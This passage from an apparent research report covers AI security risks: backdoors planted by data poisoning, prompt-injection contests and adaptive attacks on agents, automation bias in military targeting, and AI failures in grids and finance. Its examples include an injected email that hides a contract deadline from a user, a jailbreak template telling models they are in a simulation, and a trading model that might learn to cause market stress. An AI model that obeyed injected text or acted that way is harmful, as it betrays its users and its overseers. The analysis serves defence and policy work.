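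The researchers found a similar effect with examples of an AI cheating to pass a grading script. Adding clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7% when the model received the instruction that had accompanied the cheating, but hardly changed it under an ordinary instruction. Someone who tested only the poisoned examples would have found almost nothing wrong.

Clarke and colleagues used only a small digit classifier and two models with about 4 and 8 billion parameters, and they did not test the main stage of training. The German backdoor needed around 500 poisoned examples, however much clean data they added. Their results are most relevant to an agency that adapts an existing model with data from several contractors. The agency might approve each contractor's data separately and still create a backdoor by combining the datasets.

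### Hidden instructions for agents

An AI agent reads emails, web pages and files that strangers wrote, and a language model cannot reliably separate text it should obey from text it should only read. An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in the text, which is called prompt injection. DefenseScoop reported that the agents the US Army wants for defending its networks would read data from its network sensors. Some of that data could come from intruders.

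*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by Andy Zou, Maxwell Lin and colleagues, describes a public contest in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules. More than 60,000 of the attempts succeeded. Nearly all the agents took most of the forbidden actions within 10 to 100 attempts.

By then, developers had published many defences, often reporting that almost no attacks got through. Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 of them in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Most of the original tests had used a fixed list of attacks, which was much the same mistake that the designers of the image defences had made in 2018. Nasr's team revised its attacks after seeing how each defence responded, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

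The next large contest, in late 2025, also required attackers to hide what they had done. In one scenario from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline.

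The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. Attempts succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Even Opus failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, while Gemini failed in all of them. Successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so the participants were not running out of ideas.

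Dziemian and colleagues then tried a selection of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, while those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5. An opponent who can't reach the real target would therefore do better to practise on the most resistant public model. One template, telling the model it was in a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes.

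The contest has continued, with rounds through August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Developers now also publish more of their own results. The table gives attack success rates for successive Claude models, taken from two VentureBeat articles and two articles in The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

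| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Opus 4.6, coding | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 (57.1% with safeguards) |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% (2.09% with safeguards) | – |
| Opus 4.8, general test | – | 5.5% after 15 |
| Opus 5, same general test | – | 2.0% after 15 |

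Only the last two rows are directly comparable. The coding figure rose between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, which could mean that the model got worse or that the attacks got better. The failure rate also depends heavily on the setting. Opus 4.6 never failed in the coding test but failed in more than one in six first attempts when it operated a graphical interface. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 similarly resisted attacks in the chat itself better than those that arrived through tools and outside content.

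Retrying also helped attackers against Opus 4.5, raising their success rate from 4.7% after one attempt to 63% after 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would have been 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. The actual rate after 100 was lower, presumably because some targets failed quickly and others hardly ever failed.

Anthropic reported that no attack on Opus 5's browser agent succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the true share of vulnerable ones could still be as high as 2.3%, and a more skilled attacker might find more. This is still a large improvement, and it came after OpenAI acknowledged that the problem may never be fully solved.

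*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026, fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from the contests worked on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. To find out whether the models had become safe or the attacks were just outdated, the Google DeepMind researchers built an attacker out of many AI agents, which worked in teams, shared notes and could see each other's best attempts. After each attempt, a program scored how close it had come to succeeding.

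The researchers tried this on 100 invented tasks. In one, an agent books a tutoring session, and the attack succeeds if the agent also records somebody's vital signs in a health tracker. They chose harmless actions because a model may refuse a dangerous instruction when it recognises the danger, and that refusal reveals little about whether the model can ignore instructions from strangers.

The strongest attackers defeated even the most robust models in some tasks, and every model did worse as the attacker became more capable. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash, which anyone can download, resisted attacks poorly despite high scores on ordinary benchmarks. Kurakin and colleagues had turned off the separate protections around Gemini, so Google's finished products are probably harder to attack. The results suggest that models have become much better at resisting known attacks, but that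 a capable attacker can still find new ones.

An attack can also do damage without taking control of the agent, which might be enough for an enemy who only wants to slow down a headquarters. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models and found that attackers took over in 19.6% of runs on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better than most, at 8.4%, but the share of tasks it completed properly fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack.

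### What a real enemy would have

Most of these researchers had advantages that an enemy might lack. Participants in the late 2025 contest saw the whole conversation before writing an attack and knew exactly which action to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their success rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn, not an estimate of how often attacks happen in practice. Google DeepMind's attacker received a score after every attempt, whereas an enemy trying to fool a missile battery's target recogniser would get no score and might be killed if the attempt failed.

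States, however, have more time and money than researchers do. The prizes in the late 2025 contest totaled $40,000, the cost of eight drones at the Pentagon's limit of $5,000 each. *AI Integrity* points out that specialists in attacking models may lack a state's operational skills, while traditional hacking teams usually know little about attacking models. An intelligence agency can put both on the same team and give them years to work. The philosopher David Danks added in IEEE Spectrum that armed forces especially want robots for places too dangerous for soldiers, where the enemy tends to have the most control over what the robots see.

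An enemy might also start by attacking the software and networks around an AI model, which the National Academies thought could be the larger risk to operations. A break-in there could give the enemy a copy of the model, on which it could test attacks without limit, as researchers can in a laboratory.

On balance, the evidence is most worrying for agents. The contests attacked commercial models of the kind governments are buying, and an attacker only has to get the agent to read some text. The evidence is weaker for poisoning, because the published experiments used much smaller models than the leading ones. It is weakest for stickers and camouflage on a battlefield, where the attacks work less well from farther away and DARPA has not yet reported on its field tests.

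Armed forces can also limit the damage from a successful attack. Dziemian and colleagues recommend restricting what an agent can do and keeping untrusted text away from the part of the system that decides on actions. If an agent can read captured documents but cannot send messages or change files, an instruction hidden in one of them may still corrupt the agent's summary, but it can't make the agent leak the rest of the archive.

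## What military use has shown about failure and human checking

Armed forces often answer doubts about AI by saying that a person approves each decision. That approval makes up for an unreliable machine only if the person can tell when the machine is wrong and has time to intervene. Automated weapons have a long record to learn from, and in 2026 the United States used AI to help plan thousands of air strikes on Iran.

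### Patriot batteries in Iraq

On the night of 22 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Patriot's software, which did not use machine learning, classified objects mainly by how they moved, and crews had little time to question the result.

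In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the Tornado's loss. The inquiry found that Patriot had mistaken the aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The software's definition of such missiles was too broad, and the Tornado's identification transponder was probably not working. The battery was also waiting for some of its communications equipment, so the crew knew less than they should have about what else was in the air. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. According to the inquiry, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course if the crew had waited.

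In a 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, said crews operated the system largely automatically, which would suit a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq there were few missiles, and friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units. The board wanted operators to have more control over the system.

Patriot's failure rate depends on what one counts. If every unit could have misread every sortie, Patriot had about 2.5 million chances to err and shot down two friendly aircraft, a rate of roughly one in a million. But it is known to have engaged only 11 objects, nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and the two friendly aircraft, so 18% of its known engagements were mistakes of this kind. A test of how often Patriot misread passing aircraft would have made it look extremely reliable, but the 18% would matter more to a pilot it had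 targeted.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist who spent years studying Patriot crews, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that putting a person in charge of an automated weapon achieves little unless that person has the expertise to supervise it. People also find it tedious to watch a machine that is nearly always right, and they do it badly.

### A detector that was sure of itself

The Air Force's experimental missile detector was right only about 25% of the time in field testing. Major General Daniel Simpson, who disclosed the experiment in 2021, called the system "confidently wrong" and said its confidence in its answers had been about 90%.

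A reviewer with 1,000 such answers would expect about 100 mistakes but get 750. Many plans for human checking would make this worse because they send a person only the cases with low confidence scores. Under a rule to check everything below 80% confidence, a detector like this one would send very little for checking. The confidence score comes from the same training as the answer, so unfamiliar conditions can make both unreliable at once.

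### What Maven and Claude did in Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. The Pentagon planned its part of the campaign, Operation Epic Fury, with the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the software company Palantir. Maven combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to find possible targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said Maven identified the top-priority targets and helped choose weapons for them.

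Claude ran inside Maven, and accounts of its role differ. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, used Claude to generate and prioritise targets. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify points of interest. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, says Claude scanned and summarised documents, while Maven could suggest targets and rank the options for hitting them.

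The published figures also measure different things:

| Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| About 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours | A Washington Post report, cited by Kane and Chaudhry |
| 13,000 strikes in 38 days | Pentagon data, cited by Kane and Chaudhry |
| 5,000 targets in a single day | The book *Project Maven*, cited by Kane and Chaudhry |

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports 13,500 strikes and says Maven supported almost all of them. "Supported" could mean that the software found the target, or only that a planner used the software to assign an aircraft. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, describes the first 1,000 as targets that American and Israeli forces struck, not as targets that a machine proposed.

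Albergotti's sources say that AI mostly helps the Pentagon with unknown or moving targets. Fixed sites usually come from a list that analysts have compiled over decades and military lawyers have examined. Most likely, then, people had chosen many of the first day's targets long before, and AI ranked them and sped up the planning. If so, the claim that AI picked 1,000 targets in a day exaggerates its role, but nobody outside the Pentagon can say by how much.

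AI made the campaign faster. Kane and Chaudhry say its tempo was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 Iraq invasion. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, agrees that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of the strikes, but finds that this did not lead to strategic success. O'Connor writes that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had reportedly told Washington by July that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in November.

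### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. There is no final count of the dead. Iranian state media reported 168, most of them children, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children. In a U.S. Senate letter (2026) to Hegseth and Cooper, 25 Democratic senators put the reported toll at 175 or more.

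The evidence that the missile was American is strong, although the US government has not formally accepted responsibility. A US official told Michigan Public (2026) that a preliminary military assessment found the United States at fault. An AP investigation concluded that at least one US missile struck the school, and the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile landing next to it, as ProPublica reported. President Trump first blamed Iran. In July he said it was "possible" that old intelligence or an American mistake was responsible, but doubted that any report could be conclusive.

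Accounts of how it happened come mostly from anonymous officials, though several news organisations have reported much the same story. The school stood less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base, and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times. In 2019 an American analyst reportedly noted that the site seemed to have become a school, but entered the note in a tool that was not connected to the main targeting database. The senators' letter cites press reports that reviews of the site in later years also failed to correct the database.

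In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reports a more serious allegation, that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The Pentagon has not confirmed this.

An officer from outside Central Command submitted findings to the command in April, but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November. Cohen's sources also say that commanders never ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official replied that the independent investigation replaced that stage, and attributed the delay to the failures going back years.

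In September, a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The White House and State Department rejected the report. The mission's finding about the point of impact is consistent with the account of outdated intelligence, because planners could have aimed at the building believing it was part of the base. Just Security notes that the same block contained buildings used by the Guard's navy, which were lawful targets. Whether the mistake was also a crime depends largely on what precautions the planners took, which the unreleased findings presumably cover.

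### Whether AI had a part in it

The public evidence suggests that AI did not choose the school. Albergotti's sources say the compound would have been on the list of fixed targets that people had compiled and reviewed. According to Gizmodo, The New York Times reported that investigators had looked into whether AI was to blame and that officials said this was unlikely. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* likewise found that a chatbot such as Claude had apparently not played a decisive role.

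AI may still have contributed by helping planners work through the list faster than people could recheck it. O'Connor says the strike reportedly resulted from outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and "an over-reliance on AI". The claim of over-reliance is the least detailed of the three, and no published account identifies an AI recommendation about the school that an officer accepted but would otherwise have questioned.

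*US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) says commanders went ahead with the strike despite alerts, built into the Pentagon's target-development platform, that the intelligence was old. If CNN's sources are right, people disregarded a sound warning from a machine, which would be the reverse of automation bias. Albergotti adds that software could have compared old and new satellite photographs, and that a simple internet search would have turned up the school.

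The Pentagon seems to have learned a similar lesson. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, citing Bloomberg, says Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike. The software can now flag inconsistent intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. It cannot correct the main intelligence databases, so a person still has to act on its flags.

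People make such mistakes without AI too. Lawfare cites an American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 that killed at least 42 people, and a second American strike, in 2021, that killed 10 civilians, seven of them children. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The Navy's inquiry found that the ship's computer had correctly shown the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending.

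Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", not in whether a person or a machine decides. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Sharon Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one by July. These cuts are a problem for anyone who wants to field AI quickly and learn from use. The changes to Maven show that a disaster can lead to improvements within months, but that disaster killed more than a hundred children and made news around the world, whereas a small team is likely to miss a strike that wrongly kills one family.

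### How well people check a machine

Psychologists have measured automation bias since the 1990s. They distinguish *omission errors*, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not alert them to it, from *commission errors*, in which people follow the machine even though other information contradicts it.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested both kinds of error on students in a simple flight simulation. All of them had accurate instruments, and half also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid. When the aid wrongly told students to do something, about 65% obeyed, although their instruments showed that the instruction was wrong.

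Experience offers only limited protection. In a related simulator study, professional pilots who got a false engine-fire warning shut down the engine even though the other instruments were normal. Many later remembered other signs of a fire that had not been there.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues used a task closer to targeting in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). They briefly showed people a series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then showed one again without its marking and asked whether to fire a missile at it. A robot then gave an opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed with them, people changed their minds most of the time. They were right about 70% of the time before hearing the robot and about 50% afterwards, roughly what they would have achieved by guessing.

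Training may help. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI. People with no experience of AI tended to distrust it, and people with a little experience trusted it too much. Those who knew more came closer to trusting it the right amount. Most of the officers who use Maven probably had little experience with such tools until recently, which would put many of them in the group that trusts AI too much.

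None of these participants faced the real consequences of a strike, and an officer who did might be more careful, or more rushed. The studies also do not show that people are better off without the machine. In the flight simulation, students without the aid missed 3% of events. Students with it missed 41% of the events that the aid missed. If they respond to everything the aid does report, their overall miss rate is

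(share of events the aid misses) × 41%.

An aid that misses 5% of events lowers the total to about 2%, which is better than having no aid, but one that misses 10% raises it to about 4%, which is worse. The break-even point is a miss rate of about 7%.

An opponent could change this calculation by arranging for every important event to be one that the aid misses. Students with the aid would then miss 41% of these events, compared with 3% for students without it. A human check that works well enough against ordinary faults may therefore fail under attack, because the person has learned that the machine is nearly always right.

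Maven correctly recognised objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published in 2024 and reported by Air Force Times. In bad conditions, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. The software has probably improved since then, and the figures do not cover fixed targets like those on the Iran list. But an analyst who defers to a tool with accuracy this low could easily do the job worse than without it.

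### Minutes for each target

How much checking is possible depends on how many people do it. If each reviewer works h hours a day and there are R reviewers for N recommendations, then

minutes for each recommendation = 60 × h × R ÷ N.

With 12-hour shifts, no breaks and one reviewer for each target, this gives:

| Targets a day | 10 reviewers | 50 reviewers | 100 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 342 (the average over 38 days) | 21 minutes | 1 hour 45 minutes | 3 hours 31 minutes |
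| 1,000 | 7 minutes | 36 minutes | 72 minutes |
| 5,000 | 1.4 minutes | 7 minutes | 14 minutes |

If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander must each examine every target, the review times in the table fall by two-thirds. The Pentagon has not published how many reviewers it had. Those times are also correct only if every recommendation led to a strike. If reviewers rejected half, they examined twice as many targets and had half as long for each.

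Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have for review is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes are inevitable. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions. Fixed targets are a partial exception, because analysts can study them for years before a war. Albergotti's sources say reviewers would normally look at them again 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

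More time helps only if the reviewer is looking at something that would reveal the mistake. Suppose a share e of recommendations is wrong, a share v of those mistakes is visible in the material the reviewer sees, and the reviewer catches a share c of the visible ones. The number of mistakes that get through is

N × e × (1 − v × c).

If a system recommends 1,000 targets and 2% are wrong, it makes 20 mistakes. If 70% of those are visible to a reviewer, who catches 80% of the visible ones, about 9 get through. Even a reviewer with unlimited time and perfect attention would miss the 6 that aren't visible. If the number of recommendations rises to 5,000 and hurried reviewers catch only 40% of the visible mistakes, 72 get through. Five times as many targets produce about eight times as many mistaken strikes.

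At Minab, v was close to zero for anyone who relied on the main database, so repeated reviews did little good. Four independent checks that each have an even chance of finding a mistake would miss it only 6% of the time, but four people reading the same outdated entry amount to roughly one check. Connecting the analyst's note to the database, or requiring a recent photograph, would have helped more than giving each reviewer another hour.

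### Drones and boats in US tests

Approving a strike in advance also does not help if the machine then fails to do what the person intended. The Pentagon had several embarrassing public failures of this kind in 2025. Reuters reported that during a Navy test off California in July, an autonomous boat stalled, and another ran into its side and vaulted over its deck. A few weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat pulling it, throwing the captain into the water. Reuters' sources blamed software faults and human error.

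The Wall Street Journal reported in November that more than a dozen uncrewed boats running software from Anduril, a defence technology company, had stopped during another Navy exercise in May. The boats rejected commands and went into idle as a safety measure. Sailors later warned in a report that the problems could have led to deaths. In August, one of Anduril's drone interceptors crashed in a test in Oregon and started a 22-acre fire.

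Anduril replied that it develops weapons by testing often, failing and improving them, and that this makes it easier to criticise. This is a fair defence, because a test programme with no failures is probably too easy, and a boat that stops when something goes wrong is much safer than one that keeps going. The reply is less convincing about combat. According to the Journal, Ukrainian soldiers stopped using Anduril's Altius attack drones in 2024 because they crashed or missed their targets so often. Failure in combat can also be useful, as Ukraine's engineers have improved many other drones at the front, but the soldiers bore the consequences of the Altius failures.

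The stalled boats are also a rare real example of common-mode failure, because they all ran the same software and stopped together without any enemy involvement. An opponent who learned which signals make the boats go idle could use the safety measure to stop a whole fleet, and the boats would be easy to hit while their operators tried to restart them.

Autonomy has continued to improve, but in August 2026 Steckler found that drones still needed "significant pilot involvement". Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, had interviewed Pentagon officials, Ukrainian soldiers and people in the defence industry. For now, many of these machines have a person close by who can notice when something goes wrong. The boats in the tests also had engineers and a support crew, which most drones in a large war would not have.

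### What the Iran campaign cannot show

The Pentagon keeps most of the error rates classified, and the public record is not enough to work them out. One known disaster in 13,000 strikes does not mean a failure rate of 1 in 13,000, because mistakes that hit an empty building or killed one or two people may never become public. The world learned about Minab because the target was a school and so many people died. The UN mission also cited a strike at Lamerd that killed 22 civilians, for which Central Command denies responsibility.

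Even a small audit would reveal a lot. If independent analysts closely examined 300 randomly chosen strikes and found that none had hit the wrong target, they could be 95% confident that the true rate of such mistakes was below about 1%, which would still allow up to 130 mistaken strikes in the whole campaign. To learn how much AI mattered, they would also need to know what Maven recommended, what the reviewers changed and how long the reviews took. Palantir's software may well record most of this already.

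Even a complete audit would provide little evidence of how these systems perform when an enemy attacks them. No public evidence shows that Iran fed Maven false data, poisoned a model or hid instructions in the documents that Claude summarised. The Americans and Israelis struck first, and many of their targets were buildings, which Iran could not move. China would have had years to study American systems and far more resources for deceiving them. It could put decoys where Maven expects launchers, or plant reports that make a hospital look like a headquarters. A reviewer with seven minutes would then be checking the machine's answer against material that the enemy had also prepared.

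## What happens when AI fails in infrastructure and finance

An opponent can hurt a country without beating its armed forces. In December 2015, Russian hackers remotely opened circuit breakers in Ukraine and cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers for several hours. In February 2024, American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had broken into the networks of US energy, water, transport and communications companies, in some cases at least five years earlier. The agencies believed the hackers wanted to be able to disrupt these services in a crisis.

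Neither case depended on a flaw in AI. But utilities and banks are now adding AI to similar networks. Many buy it from the same few suppliers, so one faulty product could affect much of a country at once. Armed forces would suffer too, because bases run on civilian electricity and pay their contractors through civilian banks.

### How a software error becomes a physical one

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that run physical equipment, such as the controllers that open valves, start pumps and switch circuit breakers. If an office chatbot gets a number wrong, it sits in a document until somebody uses it, but in OT the next machine may act on the error within a second.

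The danger from an AI failure depends as much on the equipment around the model as on the model itself. In a waterworks, for example, a sensor measures the chlorine in the water and a controller sets the speed of the pump that adds more. Suppose an AI model chooses the target level and sets it too high. The controller speeds up the pump, as designed, and too much chlorine goes into the supply. A simple limit on the pump's speed would prevent this.

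A model that only advises can also have physical effects. Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment, so grid operators keep capacity in reserve in case their forecasts are wrong. A British start-up, Open Climate Fix, used AI to halve the errors in solar forecasts for Britain's grid operator, according to Xinhua's *Britain looks to AI to advance clean energy transition* (2026). The better forecasts save £30 million a year in reserve costs, but they also make the operator more dependent on them.

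Suppose a grid operator's forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 600 megawatts (MW), and it keeps three standard deviations, or 1,800 MW, in reserve. The reserve will be too small about 0.13% of the time. If a better model halves the standard deviation to 300 MW, the operator can cut its reserve to 900 MW and keep the same protection. But if the model later fails and the errors return to their old size, 900 MW will be too little 6.7% of the time, about 50 times as often. Operators also hold reserves for other emergencies, so a shortfall won't necessarily cause a blackout. They can reduce the risk further by running the old forecast alongside the new one and adding reserves when the two disagree.

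AI that controls equipment directly could cause failures faster. If one AI system managed 200,000 home batteries, each supplying 5 kilowatts to the grid, a bad instruction could make them all charge at 5 kilowatts instead. Within seconds, the grid would lose 1,000 megawatts of supply and gain 1,000 megawatts of demand, a swing of 2,000 megawatts. After a lightning strike in August 2019, Britain lost more generation than its 1,000 megawatts of fast reserves could replace, and automatic protection cut off about 1.1 million customers to save the rest of the grid.

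### What the security agencies advise

The most detailed international advice is in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, wrote it with the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. They sort the uses of AI by how close each one is to the machinery:

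| Level | What is there | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small models that spot anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 | Control screens for one process | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3 | Systems that oversee a whole site | Predicting maintenance and advising operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that analyse data and speed up office work |

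Levels 0 to 3 mostly use narrow predictive models, while language models usually stay in the business networks. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, partly because such models can make up plausible but false information. Khlaaf and Myers West want much the same restriction for military systems, and the NSA, a military intelligence agency, has endorsed it for civilian ones.

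The agencies also advise owners not to let AI control equipment without a person involved, because trouble can escalate before operators notice it. Where possible, the OT network should send data out to the AI system without giving that system permanent access to the network. An intruder who took over the AI, perhaps by prompt injection, could then give bad advice but could not use that connection to control the equipment. Owners should also decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before they go back to conventional automation or manual control.

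Testing should start on dedicated test equipment, then move to realistic systems with real hardware, and only then to the live plant. CISA and its partners expect testing to continue there, including regular red-team attacks. They want staff to keep practising manual operation and to check the AI against other evidence, such as a second sensor's reading or the sound of a machine.

They also ask owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a model checks a generator every minute, catches every real fault and gives a false alarm on only 0.1% of checks. If the generator develops one fault a month, the model will raise about 43 false alarms for every real one. Operators could easily start to ignore its alarms, even though the model is right on 99.9% of checks.

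Some manufacturers now build AI into the devices they sell, so a utility could acquire AI without deciding to use it. The AI may also need an internet connection to work. The agencies suggest contracts that require manufacturers to disclose AI features and let the owner turn them off.

This advice is sensible but voluntary, and the agencies leave each owner to set its own thresholds. Human oversight also works better for a water tank that takes an hour to fill than for a power grid that can fail in seconds. In faster systems, most of the protection has to come from automatic limits that don't depend on the AI.

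### Where AI advises and where it controls

In electricity, AI is still used mostly for advice. Lucy Yu, the British government's AI champion for clean energy, drew on about 80 survey responses and more than 40 interviews for the *Interim AI Adoption Plan* (2026). Yu found that companies already use AI to forecast, plan networks and maintain equipment, but that grids that run some operations autonomously were "neither mature nor commonplace" anywhere in the world. Yu would like more autonomy, including AI that manages every neighbourhood's batteries, heating and cars as a single power plant. The final review, *AI deployment in electricity networks*, which the government published in September 2026, recommends clear governance as systems become more autonomous.

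Some AI already controls equipment. Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (2026) mentions automated control of devices such as battery storage. Ofgem, which regulates energy in Great Britain, accepts that nobody can fully test an AI system and that poor management of AI in linked infrastructure could cause power cuts. It thinks it may be impossible to work out how uncertain an AI component is, so it expects the rest of the system to provide much of the reliability, for instance through conventional safety devices or a second, different model that checks the first.

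Ofgem's *AI assurance call for input* (June 2026) acknowledges that good governance may not give enough confidence in how AI performs in practice. A company can have a risk committee, a policy and a named person in charge, and still not know how often its model is wrong. The regulator has since proposed guidance on how companies should gather evidence of how their AI performs.

American regulators are asking similar questions. On 17 September 2026, New York's regulators launched an audit of how gas, water and electric utilities use AI (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). Until regulators know which utilities use which AI products, they can't tell how many utilities would fail together.

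Banks have given AI somewhat more freedom. Card-fraud software routinely blocks payments without human review, because a customer at a till won't wait for an analyst. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Most firms didn't yet have access to capable agents, so the fully autonomous share has probably risen since.

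### Models that trade alike

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) examines how AI could spread trouble through the financial system. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks and regulators from the world's largest economies, described many of the same dangers in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Both institutions worry that firms using similar models will make similar trades.

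Suppose many funds train their models on the same market data, or buy them from the same company. The models favour the same shares, so the funds end up owning them. When prices fall, the models all see the same warning signs and sell. That pushes prices down further, and the models sell again. If every 1% fall causes enough selling to lower prices by another k%, an initial fall of s grows to

total fall = s + s × k + s × k² + … = s ÷ (1 − k),

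where k is less than 1. A 2% fall becomes 2.5% if k is 0.2, and 10% if k is 0.8. If k reaches 1, the fall continues until other investors decide to buy or the exchange halts trading. When models differ, some buy while others sell, which keeps k low. The more alike they are, the higher it gets.

The Bank of England also raised the possibility that a trading model could learn that it profits from market stress and then act to cause it.

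An opponent could start a market fall with false information. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and reported explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 lost about $136 billion in value within minutes, and trading programs that scan the news probably did some of the selling. Prices recovered almost as fast once people realised the report was false. A similar report during a war would take longer to disprove.

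However, some evidence suggests that AI traders might make bubbles less likely. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), US Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee ran a classic trading experiment with language models. The models copied other traders less than people usually do, and relied mainly on their own information. But models could still all sell at once without copying each other, if they interpret the same news in the same way.

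Nobody has measured k for AI traders in a real crisis. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the Bank is running simulations to learn more, focusing on "herding" that could worsen a sell-off. The Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, was replying to a parliamentary committee that had accused the Bank of waiting to see what would happen.

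The failure at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, shows how fast automated trading can go wrong, although the trades did not involve AI. In July 2012 its staff installed new trading software but missed one of eight servers. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on an old function, and that function was still on the eighth server. When the market opened on 1 August, that server began sending orders without keeping track of how many had already been filled. In about 45 minutes Knight made some 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It lost more than $460 million and needed a rescue from other investors within days.

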